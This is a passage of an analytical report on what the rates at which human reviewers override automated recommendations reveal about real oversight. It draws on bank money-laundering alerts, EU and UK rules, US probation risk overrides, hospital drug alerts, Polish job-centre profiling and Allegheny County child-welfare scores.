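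These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Many financial crime tools will probably never fall under Article 14. Annex III lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. It doesn't list investigating money-laundering alerts for a bank. If a bank fed the agent's findings into its credit scores, it would be harder to claim that the agent is outside the rules.

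The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, due to apply from July 2027, is more directly relevant. It allows banks to use automated processes, including AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer. Customers can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious transaction report. The regulation doesn't require a particular override rate either.

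### Which bank decisions the rules could reach

Most sign-offs on alerts have no immediate effect on the customer, so much of the work that an override rate covers may be outside the rules on automated decisions. The answer depends on what the bank does next:

| Bank decision | Could it count as a significant decision about the customer? |
|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Probably not, since the customer's position doesn't change |
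| Escalating an alert | Usually not by itself, but possibly if a restriction follows almost automatically |
| Freezing an account | Yes, and the ICO uses a freeze over suspected fraud as an example |
| Refusing a customer or closing an account | Very likely, since it ends or prevents access to banking |
| Reporting a customer to the authorities | Unclear, and may depend on what follows |

One customer may not notice a frozen account for a week, while another may miss a rent payment because of it. When a bank can't reliably tell these customers apart, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone.

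Reports to the authorities are the hardest case, because telling a customer about a report can itself be an offence, which makes the usual safeguards hard to apply. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists automatically flagging and reporting transactions among the benefits of automation, so the regulator evidently doesn't object to this in principle. In the EU, recital 71 of the GDPR mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something a law may authorise, which gives banks a possible exception to Article 22.

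Suppose the restaurant banked in Britain. An agent recommends escalating the alert, an investigator agrees after 20 seconds, and a second team closes the account because its policy is to drop any business with an escalated structuring alert. The bank has two human signatures on file, but neither person considered whether this owner should lose his account. The bank would therefore struggle to show meaningful involvement in the decision to close it, and an override rate for alerts wouldn't cover that decision.

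### Does routine agreement prove that nobody reviewed?

Routine agreement can be strong evidence that staff aren't reviewing cases, or almost no evidence of it, depending on how good the agent is. Suppose a bank's agent recommends 400 account freezes in a year and staff override only 2. So few overrides would be unsurprising if staff weren't reading the cases.

Now suppose the reviewer was reading, would catch 80% of the agent's errors and would never override a correct recommendation. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer should make about 6 overrides, and the chance of 2 or fewer overrides is about 5%. Someone who initially thought real and absent review were equally likely should now be about 96% sure that review was absent. If the agent is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the chance of 2 or fewer overrides is about 78%, and that person should be only 56% sure.

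The ICO's second condition avoids any assumption about the agent's error rate by asking the organisation for evidence of the assessments themselves.

The GDPR's accountability principle requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, however often its staff agree with the software, so routine agreement does not shift the burden of proof to the bank. High agreement does make a regulator more likely to ask for that evidence. A bank with a 10% override rate must also be able to demonstrate compliance for the 90% of recommendations that its staff accepted, because the ICO applies its criteria to every decision.

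Past overrides help the bank show that its investigators had the authority to disagree. To show that their review was meaningful in other respects, the bank needs detailed records of the recommendations they accepted. The ICO wants organisations to train reviewers to explain acceptances as well as rejections. An explanation is useful evidence only if the investigator wrote it, but an agent that drafts the whole case file can easily draft the explanation too.

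## What high override rates meant among probation officers and hospital prescribers

Data protection authorities worry about staff who almost never override a system. Frequent overrides show that staff are free to disagree, but not that they are right when they do. Researchers have checked whether overrides were right in US federal probation and in hospital prescribing. Most of their data dates from before 2018, and the systems were scored questionnaires and rule-based warnings, so the results are evidence about how people review recommendations, not about how good today's AI agents are.

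### Probation officers who raised the risk level

Federal probation officers in the US score each person they supervise on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. Its 15 items cover things like criminal record, work and drug use, and the total places the person at low, low/moderate, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers see higher-risk people more often. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can override it if a supervisor approves. Under court policy, overrides were supposed to be fairly rare. The policy listed four groups for whom they were allowed, including people with sex offences and people with severe mental illness, and officers had to justify any other override in writing.

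Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, studied 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013. Officers overrode 9.4% of them, and 98% of those overrides were upward. The override rate was 77% for people convicted of sex offences and 5% for people convicted of drug offences. The researchers then looked at how many people police arrested over the next 12 months:

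| Original risk level | Arrest rate, level left unchanged | Arrest rate, level raised to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

Officers moved 1,272 people from low risk to high risk. If the officers had noticed dangers that the questionnaire missed, these people should have been arrested more often than others with low scores, but the rates were almost the same. The same was true of arrests for violent offences, so the officers hadn't picked out people who were more likely to commit serious offences either.

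The overrides themselves may well have helped prevent arrests. Officers had contact with those 1,272 people about three times a month, compared with once a month for other low-scoring people, and people with overrides were much more likely to receive treatment. But for this attention to explain the whole table, it would have had to lower arrests to almost exactly the rate for the original level at three different levels, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

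*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to 259,571 people. Officers overrode 10.6% of the classifications, and about 99% of the overrides were to a higher risk level. The policy on sex offences accounted for 45% of them, and officers' own discretion for 48%.

The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, which here is the chance that someone arrested within two years had a higher risk level than someone who wasn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Among people with overrides, the original levels scored 0.67 and the officers' levels scored 0.56. For sex-offence overrides, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.51 because officers had put 93% of these people at the highest level, which left little difference in level between those who were later arrested and those who weren't. Discretionary overrides lowered the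 score less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

AUC only measures ranking, so it can miss bad overrides. If officers had raised every one of these people by exactly one level, the ranking, and therefore the AUC, would have stayed the same, even if every move was a mistake. The comparison of arrest rates in the 2016 study is better evidence of whether the overrides were mistakes. The 2020 study also responds weakly to the objection about closer supervision. It points out that the overall arrest rate was 15% under both the original and the adjusted levels, but the two rates had to match because they describe the same people.

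Much of the damage came more from a rule than from individual judgement. Court policy recommended placing people with sex offences at the highest level while the officer investigated, then moving them down if they proved not to be dangerous. Many of these overrides were precautions, so it is a little unfair to score them as predictions. The courts have since changed the policy, and officers now assign a level only after the investigation.

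The discretionary overrides are harder to defend. Over half of the reasons officers gave were things the questionnaire had already counted, such as drug problems or a criminal record. Other reasons, such as electronic location monitoring, suggested a heavier workload more than a higher risk.

One of the 2020 study's authors helped build the questionnaire, but studies of other tools have mostly had similar results. In a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues summarise, officers made 237 overrides, mostly downward, and accuracy still fell. In a study of young people in Ohio, the fall was not statistically significant. Even so, Cohen and colleagues don't recommend banning overrides. They warn that officers who couldn't override a score might manipulate the answers that produce it.

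A bank with similar figures, whose staff overrode one recommendation in ten, nearly always upward and with a supervisor's approval each time, could make a strong case that its human review was real. The probation officers' review was real in the sense that they had the authority to disagree and used it, but it made the classifications less accurate.

### Prescribers who dismiss drug warnings

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs through software that warns them if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another drug that interacts with it. A doctor who orders the drug despite the warning makes a downward override.

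Overrides are far more common among prescribers than among probation officers. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimates from earlier studies that prescribers override 79.8% of drug-interaction warnings. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies.

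To judge overrides, researchers usually write criteria based on medical guidelines. A pharmacist or doctor then reads each patient's record and decides whether it was reasonable to go ahead. It might have been, for instance, if the patient had taken the same combination before without harm. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides, most of which included such judgements. These are some of the results:

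| Warnings | Period | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies, outpatients | 2009–2011 | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function, same outpatient study | 2009–2011 | 78% | 12% |
| Drug interactions, same outpatient study | 2009–2011 | 60% | 12% |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 2009–2011 | 60% | 68% |
| Drug interactions, intensive care | 2016–2017 | 92% | 82% |

In the outpatient study, prescribers overrode allergy warnings and kidney warnings at almost the same rate. Nearly all of the allergy overrides were justified, but almost none of the kidney overrides were. A hospital could not have learned this from the override rates alone.

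The primary care figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate. So even the prescribers who overrode most often were right about two-thirds of the time. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

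Oddly, experts approved 68% of those overrides but only 12% in the outpatient study, which covered the same kind of warning in the same years. If anything, the heaviest overriders should have done worse. The two studies may have used different criteria or covered different drugs. Within each study, the experts agreed closely with one another, with kappa scores of 0.84 and 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But this doesn't guarantee that experts using other criteria would reach the same verdict.

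The review by Poly and colleagues reports that up to 95% of overrides of interaction warnings were appropriate, but the highest figure for these warnings in its own table is 84%.

Most research on these warnings doesn't assess whether the overrides were appropriate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

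### Later outcomes and expert judgement

Researchers can use later arrests to test probation overrides as a group, but not to determine whether any one override was right. Police will arrest some people whose risk was low. Arrests also leave out crimes that the police never discover, and an override can affect whether the person is later arrested.

Experts can judge single decisions and consider what the prescriber knew at the time. But their verdict depends on the criteria they use, and it isn't a blind second review because they already know what the prescriber decided. An inappropriate override also doesn't always hurt anyone, and only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at harm to patients.

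Studies that judge only overrides also can't measure a catch rate. The 68% in primary care, for example, doesn't cover the warnings that prescribers accepted, because the experts didn't check them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) sampled accepted warnings as well. It found that many doctors who had accepted a warning later placed the same order again, and it counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours. A bank could likewise check whether investigators who accept a recommended closure reopen the alert soon afterwards.

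Banks could also adapt the probation method to upward overrides. Suppose investigators escalate 300 alerts that the agent would have closed, and 12 of them lead to a SAR. The bank then randomly selects 300 alerts of the same types from those that investigators agreed to close, and puts them through the same full investigation without telling the case team which alerts are which. If 12 of these also lead to a SAR, the investigators did no better than picking alerts at random. The bank would also learn that about 4% of its closures should have led to a report.

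### Finding the cause of a high rate in a bank's log

If investigators override 20% of an agent's recommendations, the overrides can have several causes, sometimes at once. One is that the agent may need revision, which is how bank examiners often interpreted frequent overrides of a model.

People fill in the reason field badly, although it is the obvious place to look for why they overrode. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that 37.7% of overrides in two Saudi hospitals had no recorded reason, and that 68% of the free-text entries were meaningless. A reason can also show that the person hasn't decided yet. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 59.6% of warnings about blood pressure in kidney patients, and their most common reason was that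 they would measure it again. In the 2016 probation study, 45% of the overrides that officers had filed as discretionary were policy overrides. A bank should therefore check reason codes against the other fields in the log.

If the override rate is high because the agent is weak, most investigators will override it on the same kinds of alert, and blind second reviewers will usually side with them. The bank can look for a fact that the overridden recommendations have in common. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Prescribers overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such drugs before, and 4% of the rest. They were clearly using a fact that the warnings weren't based on, though we can't tell from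 the log whether they were right to. In a bank, the equivalent might be an agent that keeps recommending escalation for restaurants whose cash takings are already on file.

Reviewers sometimes override an alert because it appears at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a warning that appeared when doctors opened a medication check before the pharmacists had finished their part. Reviewers would override a compliance agent for the same reason if it ran before the customer's documents arrived, and the timestamps would show that it ran too early.

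A weak agent can also lead people to reject its good advice. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. Ray and colleagues suggest that similarly high override rates for every type of warning would point to this kind of alert fatigue. A bank could check whether investigators close recommended escalations at the same rate regardless of the alert type and the agent's stated confidence. If so, the investigators may have stopped reading the recommendations.

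**Instructions that differ from policy.** The agent may be following its instructions correctly while the investigators follow a different rule. Override rates will then be very high in one category and low elsewhere, as in probation, where they were 77% for sex offences and 5% for drug offences. Suppose the agent's instructions tell it to close a structuring alert if the deposits match expected takings, but the bank's policy is to escalate any unexplained change near the threshold. Nearly every investigator would override those closures, in the same direction and for the same reason. The bank can then compare the policy files named in the log with its current policy. It also has to decide which is right, because the probation officers were following policy too.

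Staff may also be unsure what the policy is. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of hospital drug cabinets, describes nurses who take medicines before a pharmacist has checked the order. It links frequent use of this override to conflicting procedures and confusion about when it is allowed. In a bank's log, this would look like each investigator treating the same category of alert consistently, but differently from other investigators.

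A high override rate soon after launch may reflect early distrust. To check, the bank can plot the rate by weeks since launch and by how many sign-offs each investigator has completed. In the painkiller study, prescribers overrode between 34% and 40% of warnings in every year from 2020 to 2024, so newness can't explain that rate. If a bank's rate falls from 20% to 8%, investigators may have learned when to trust the agent, or they may have stopped checking. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of correct responses from an established baseline, though nobody has validated this measure yet. To use it, a bank would need blind second reviews of samples from both the first weeks and later months.

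A few investigators who override heavily can raise a bank's overall rate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 40 prescribers, or 6.8% of the total, triggered almost half of the kidney warnings and overrode 90.5% of them. The overall override rate was 78.2%, so the other prescribers must have overridden roughly two-thirds of theirs, and the rate would have been high even without the heavy overriders. A bank can check this by recalculating its rate without the investigators who override most.

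Reviewers whose override rates are compared should also handle similar alerts. In the painkiller study, rheumatologists overrode 57% of warnings and emergency doctors 4%. Rheumatologists probably see more patients who already take these drugs, so the gap may not reflect a difference in attitude. Assigning alerts at random for a month would remove most of this problem.

Some overrides happen because competent investigators disagree about alerts that have no clear answer. These overrides will be spread across investigators and concentrated on recommendations the agent made with middling confidence. Supervisors who review the decisions will reverse overrides about as often as acceptances. The bank can measure this disagreement directly by giving 200 alerts to pairs of investigators who see neither the agent's recommendation nor each other's decision. If the pairs disagree on 18% of the alerts,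 an override rate of 20% means that investigators disagree with the agent about as often as they disagree with each other. Retraining the agent on those overrides wouldn't help much, because the investigators don't agree on what it should learn.

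## Why reviewers suppress disagreement or disagree for show: Polish job centres and bank investigators

An investigator can accept the agent's recommendation even though she thinks it's wrong, because disagreeing would take too long or get her into trouble. She can also override a recommendation she thinks is right, because her manager wants to see some disagreement. In both cases, the logged decision doesn't reflect her opinion. Researchers have documented suppressed disagreement in Polish job centres. The case that bank investigators suppress disagreement or disagree for show is based on their incentives.

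### Polish counsellors who could change the computer's category

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help that person could apply for. The software already held eight facts about each person, such as age, sex and education, and a counsellor entered the answers to 16 more questions during an interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that each answer carried 0 to 8 points, which the software added up. More than 22 points put a person in the second profile, and more than 59 in the third.

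People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. The third profile covered about a third of the unemployed, excluded them from the regular programmes and offered them hardly anything else. They also had no right to appeal, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

Counsellors could change the profile, but ministry figures in the same article show that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. *Time to Question if We Should* (Delobelle, Scott and colleagues) gives an acceptance rate of 99.4%, taken from a 2015 report by the Polish digital rights foundation Panoptykon, which mainly covered the system's lack of transparency and its discriminatory effects (Panoptykon, 2016). *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that counsellors corrected fewer than 4% of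 profiles.

Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how. The average counsellor had 234 unemployed people to handle in 2014. If every counsellor had profiled that many, and every profile had been equally likely to be changed, about three-quarters of counsellors would have changed at least one. The changes therefore seem to have been concentrated among some counsellors or offices, although caseloads varied too much for this to be more than a rough check. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* fits this pattern, describing some offices where the computer's result was final and others where it was one part of a wider assessment.

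According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The software added to both problems. A counsellor could accept a profile without justification, but to change one she had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. She also saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered all such changes.

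These accounts are not fully independent, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and AlgorithmWatch's writer had both worked on the Panoptykon report. But the ministry's records support the claim that counsellors had little time. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took no more than four minutes. A counsellor who spent three minutes typing a justification would have used up most of the next person's interview.

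There is some evidence that counsellors were unhappy with the profiles they so rarely overrode. Delobelle and colleagues, citing a 2021 Polish study, report that staff accepted profiles even when they knew the profiles were wrong. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch. Those are opinions of the tool as a whole, so they can't be converted into a share of wrong profiles, but they show dissatisfaction that an acceptance rate above 99% did not reveal.

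Nobody knows how many profiles the counsellors should have changed. Civil servants had written most of the questionnaire, and the scoring reflected their ideas about what made someone employable. It did not use past data to predict who would find work, so there was no obvious standard for calling a profile wrong.

### Disagreement that never reached the log

Counsellors could also influence the profile without overriding it. They asked questions that sounded open-ended, then chose the closest answer from a list that the unemployed person couldn't see. Suppose someone had 62 points, including 4 because the counsellor had ticked health insurance as the main reason for registering. If this person also wanted help finding work, the counsellor could reasonably tick that instead, for 0 points. The total would fall to 58, the software would assign the second profile, and the counsellor would accept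 it.

The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options but did not include homelessness. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Another approach in the same office was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever their automatic score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) adds that some staff adjusted the profile to what the person wanted. The third profile's one attraction was free health insurance without any duty to look for work.

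Cohen and colleagues feared this kind of manipulation in US probation. A bank investigator could do the same if she can add a note to the file and run the agent again. After two or three attempts, the agent recommends what she wanted, and she accepts. If the log kept only the final recommendation, the bank would count her repeated disagreement as an agreement. The log should therefore keep every recommendation the agent made on an alert, along with any changes to the inputs between runs.

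The Polish government withdrew the system in 2019 for reasons unrelated to the override rate. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have set out in law which data the tool could use. The Supreme Audit Office had also found the exclusion of people in the third profile discriminatory.

### When it pays an investigator to disagree

A simple model shows how rules like Poland's can suppress disagreement even among people who notice mistakes. Suppose an investigator has read a file and puts the chance that the agent is wrong at p. Three costs matter to her:

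- a is the penalty she expects if she agrees and the agent was wrong
- b is the penalty she expects if she overrides and the agent was right
- c is the effort of overriding, beyond the effort of agreeing

Agreeing costs her p·a on average. Overriding costs her (1 − p)·b + c. She overrides when agreeing would cost more, which rearranges to:

p > (b + c) ÷ (a + b)

With a = 10, b = 4 and c = 3, the threshold is 7 ÷ 14, or 0.5, so she overrides only if she thinks the agent is more likely wrong than right. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that it is wrong, she signs, although the bank would probably want to know about her doubts.

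The penalty a has to be averaged over all wrong agreements, including those nobody discovers. If the penalty for a discovered mistake is 200 and the bank discovers 5% of them, a is 10. If it discovers only 1%, a falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 7 ÷ 6. No probability can be that high, so she never overrides, even when she is certain that the agent is wrong. This happens whenever a is less than c, whatever the value of b. A promise not to punish honest mistakes wouldn't change her behaviour, because the effort of overriding would still exceed the penalty she expects for agreeing.

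The Polish counsellors were probably close to this position. Changing a profile took time and attracted scrutiny, while counsellors who accepted wrong profiles were likely to hear about few of them again, because people had no formal appeal. Some people did complain under administrative law.

Rewards have the opposite effect. A reward of 5 for each override exceeds the effort, so c becomes −2 and the first threshold drops from 0.5 to 2 ÷ 14, or about 0.14. With a reward of 8, she overrides even when she is sure the agent is right, because the reward exceeds the combined effort and penalty of 7.

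To see what this does to an override rate, return to the invented queue of 10,000 alerts with 200 wrong recommendations. Give the investigator an ability score of 2 on the scale from signal detection theory, and assume that she judges probabilities accurately:

| Incentives | Threshold | Override rate | Errors caught | Correct recommendations changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 4, c = 3 | Never overrides | 0% | 0 | 0 |
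| a = 10, b = 4, c = 3 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 34 | 16 |
| The same, with a reward of 5 | 0.14 | 2.9% | 96 | 198 |
| The same, with a reward of 8 | Always overrides | 100% | 200 | 9,800 |

Her skill and the agent are the same in every row. A small reward may be justified, since she catches 62 more errors in the third row than in the second. If missed crimes do enough harm, the bank may accept 182 more unnecessary changes in exchange. But it could no longer cite the 2.9% as evidence of how its investigators behave when left to their own judgement.

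The model leaves out the effort of reading the file. An investigator who is never going to override has no selfish reason to read it, so if a bank discourages disagreement, its investigators may first stop overriding and later stop reviewing. The model also treats investigators as purely self-interested. Someone who would hate to let a launderer through has a high a regardless of what her manager does, which may be why some people disagree even when it does them no good.

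### Bank rules that discourage disagreement

The most direct parallel with Poland is a form that requires reasons only for overrides. If an investigator has 90 seconds per alert and an explanation takes five minutes, each override puts her more than three alerts behind on her daily target.

Quality scores can do more damage because they can record a correct override as a mistake. Suppose two investigators each get 300 recommendations from the agent, 6 of which are wrong. One corrects all 6 and the other accepts everything. If the bank grades them against the agent's answers, the first scores 98% and the second 100%. The scores would be reversed if the bank used the correct answers instead.

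A bank could end up with such a scoring system by accident. Quality checkers under time pressure may start from the agent's long, well-cited rationale and ask only investigators who disagreed with it to explain why.

Some banks might also require a supervisor to approve each override. This adds a delay and draws attention to the investigator, so it raises both b and c. The supervisor also sees only the disagreements, although in a weak review most of the undetected errors are in the agreements.

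Requiring approval doesn't always suppress overrides. US probation officers needed approval and a written justification, but still made discretionary changes to about 5% of risk levels, roughly nine times the early Polish rate for all changes. A plausible explanation is that a probation officer may face serious blame if someone left at low risk reoffends, while a job counsellor faced little if someone missed a training course. Neither set of studies tested that explanation, and the jobs differ in many other ways. But it fits the model, in which reviewers will complete a tedious form to override if *a* is large enough.

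### Escalation as self-protection

If closing the wrong alert could end an investigator's career and escalating an innocent one has almost no consequences for her, she has good reason to escalate whenever she has any doubt. If the agent recommends closure and a = 100, b = 1 and c = 3, the threshold is 4 ÷ 101, or about 4%.

With the same ability as before, if 200 of the agent's 10,000 recommended closures were wrong, she would escalate about 1,010 alerts, and around 150 of those overrides would be right. A 10% rate of upward overrides looks like strong evidence of independent review, and she would catch about three-quarters of the agent's mistakes. But she would also send about 860 alerts for further investigation that did not need it. The case team would spend time on these, and some innocent customers might be reported to the authorities.

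The direction depends heavily on who does the extra work. If she hands the case to another team, c might be 3, as in this example. If she has to investigate it and draft a report herself, c might be 60, which raises the threshold from 4% to about 60%. Two banks with equally nervous investigators could therefore have very different override rates just because they divide the work differently.

Self-protection also affects how investigators respond when the agent recommends escalation. An investigator who fears closing the wrong alert will accept nearly all of these recommendations, including the ones she thinks are a waste of time. The log then contains many upward overrides and almost no downward ones. An agent that is too lenient would produce the same pattern.

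Timing may help to tell these explanations apart. If upward overrides jump in the week after the bank disciplines an investigator, and neither the agent's version nor the mix of alerts has changed, the cause is more likely to be fear than a new weakness in the agent. The outcomes of the escalated cases are a less reliable guide. In the example, about 15% of the self-protective escalations were right, compared with 2% of closures chosen at random, so the investigator was using her judgement but escalating on very little doubt.

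### What a minimum override target would produce

A manager told that a 0.1% override rate looks like rubber-stamping can raise the rate simply by telling staff to override more. It is unclear whether any bank has set a formal minimum, but the arithmetic of setting one is unfavourable.

With a target of 3%, an investigator who signs 300 recommendations a month must override 9. If the agent is wrong on 2% of them, she will see about 6 errors. Even if she catches every one, she has to change 3 correct recommendations to meet the target. If the vendor cuts the agent's error rate to 0.5%, she has to change 7 or 8 correct recommendations, so the target does more harm as the agent gets better.

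It also gives her a reason to choose the easiest and least risky overrides. Changing "dismiss" to "monitor" on a harmless customer is much easier than escalating a difficult case. She might even override at random to avoid the effort of choosing. In the invented queue, random overrides left twice as many wrong outcomes as following the agent every time.

Staff who disagree for show would probably leave traces in the log, but each one has an innocent explanation:

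| Trace | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many edits that change only wording | The investigator is tidying a narrative that others will read | Compare the versions and count changes of fact or reasoning |
| Overrides bunched before a reporting date | Hard alerts wait until the end of the month | Compare the dates on which the alerts arrived |
| Overrides that someone later reverses | New evidence arrived, or the supervisor trusts the agent too much | Ask a blind second reviewer |
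| Many investigators landing exactly on the target | Few, if the group is large | Look for a gap just below the target |
| Overrides without opening any evidence | The investigator already knew the customer | Compare her stated reason with the file |

Trivial edits would be worth making only if the bank counts them as overrides. If it does, a team that wanted to look busy could edit 60 narratives, which is much easier than changing 60 outcomes.

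Bunching is easy to test for. Suppose an investigator makes 12 overrides in a month with 20 working days, and 8 of them fall in the last three days. If each override were equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of 8 or more in those three days would be about 1 in 14,000. An even spread is therefore very unlikely, but a backlog of hard alerts could also explain the bunching. It would be more suspicious if overrides dropped straight after the reporting date while the backlog stayed the same.

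Reversals need careful interpretation because a supervisor may have the same incentives as the investigator. In the one-month log, supervisors reversed 6 of the 30 overrides (20%) and 10 of the 330 acceptances (3%). Some of the overrides may have been for show, or the supervisors may have found it easier to side with the agent. The clearest sign of overriding for show would be an investigator overriding a recommendation in the last week of one month, then restoring the agent's outcome herself in the first week of the next with no new evidence.

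### What it costs to fix the incentives

Training may not address the problem, because teaching an investigator about automation bias doesn't shorten the form she has to fill in. Delobelle and colleagues argue that counsellors' training should reinforce the idea that they can contest a system's output. That would help someone who didn't know she was allowed to disagree, but half of the Polish counsellors had already disagreed at least once. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) observes that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make people over-rely on automated systems. She identifies four other kinds of influence on staff in the Polish case: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

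Requiring reasons for agreements as well as overrides would take about 83 hours for 10,000 alerts, at 30 seconds each. The bank could instead ask for reasons on a random 5% of alerts, which would take about four hours. It would have to make sure the investigator can't avoid the question by changing her decision, and many of the answers will be boilerplate.

Checking more of the accepted recommendations raises a, the chance that the bank discovers a wrong agreement. In the example where the investigator's penalty for a discovered mistake is 200, she never disagrees if the bank discovers 1% of wrong agreements, but her threshold for disagreeing returns to 0.5 if it discovers 5%. With roughly 10,000 acceptances, the bank would need about 500 blind second reviews instead of 100, assuming that the second reviewer always recognises a mistake. The 400 extra reviews would take 200 hours at half an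 hour each. Planted errors could replace some of these reviews, because the bank already knows the right answer.

The bank could also leave the discovery rate at 1% and raise the penalty from 200 to 1,000. This would cost it almost nothing and have the same effect on a. But if the higher penalty applies only to wrong closures, investigators would probably escalate more cases to protect themselves.

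Making it easier and safer to disagree is cheaper than either. With a still at 2, suppose the bank cuts the effort of overriding from 3 to 1 and stops penalising overrides made in good faith. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, which would otherwise have taken 400 extra checks to reach. Both changes are necessary, because she still never overrides if the bank only removes the penalty, and she waits until she is 83% sure if it only cuts the effort. The drawback is that someone who overrides carelessly also escapes blame, so supervisors would have to distinguish a poor reason from a reasonable one that turned out wrong.

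Supervisors can remove the stigma of needing approval for an override by reviewing equal numbers of overrides and agreements without knowing which are which. With 50 overrides a month, they would review 100 decisions instead of 50, and some urgent escalations would have to go ahead before being reviewed.

If the bank drops override targets, it loses a number that is easy to report. Managers would still see the rate, but they would have to read cases before praising or blaming anyone for it. If they also stopped using individual rates in performance reviews, investigators would have less reason to adjust their rates, but managers would find it harder to act against an investigator who signs everything unread.

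An anonymous survey is the easiest way to find out whether investigators are suppressing disagreement. The bank can ask them what share of last month's recommendations they accepted despite thinking the agent was probably wrong. If the answers average 4% and the override rate is 0.5%, investigators are holding back most of their disagreement. Their memories will be imperfect, and some won't believe the survey is anonymous. But the Polish job centres called their profiling tool useless when the government asked, even though their counsellors hardly ever changed its results.

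## Testing reviewers against known errors: child welfare screening and airport X-rays

A survey can show that investigators are holding back disagreement, but not how many wrong recommendations they fail to notice. To measure that, a bank needs some recommendations that it knows are wrong. A Pennsylvania county accidentally created such a test when a software fault produced wrong risk scores for child welfare screening. Airports create similar tests by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

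### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

When someone phones Allegheny County's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to screen the referral in, meaning send someone to investigate. From August 2016, the worker also saw a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from county records on the people involved. The score reflected the risk that the county would later remove a child from home or receive another call about the child. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the software labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

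For a time, database queries wrongly returned 0 for some of the model's inputs. The model could therefore treat a parent with a long history in the county's records as having none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with scores recalculated from the correct data. Their analysis covered 11,802 referrals and excluded those the county was legally required to investigate.

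The comparison holds the displayed score constant. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been similar.

Workers also screened in 66% of all referrals labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those where the label was wrong. This means they overrode 34% of these labels overall, which is the only rate a log would have shown, and 43% of the wrong ones. The override rate for correct labels must therefore have been below 34%.

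Some evidence suggests that the workers' judgement was good. Among the referrals they screened in with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services in more than half of those whose score had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the referrals they screened out.

The workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They screened in clearly fewer of these referrals only when the displayed score was in the highest range. A bank that tested its investigators only on wrong closures could miss this kind of weakness.

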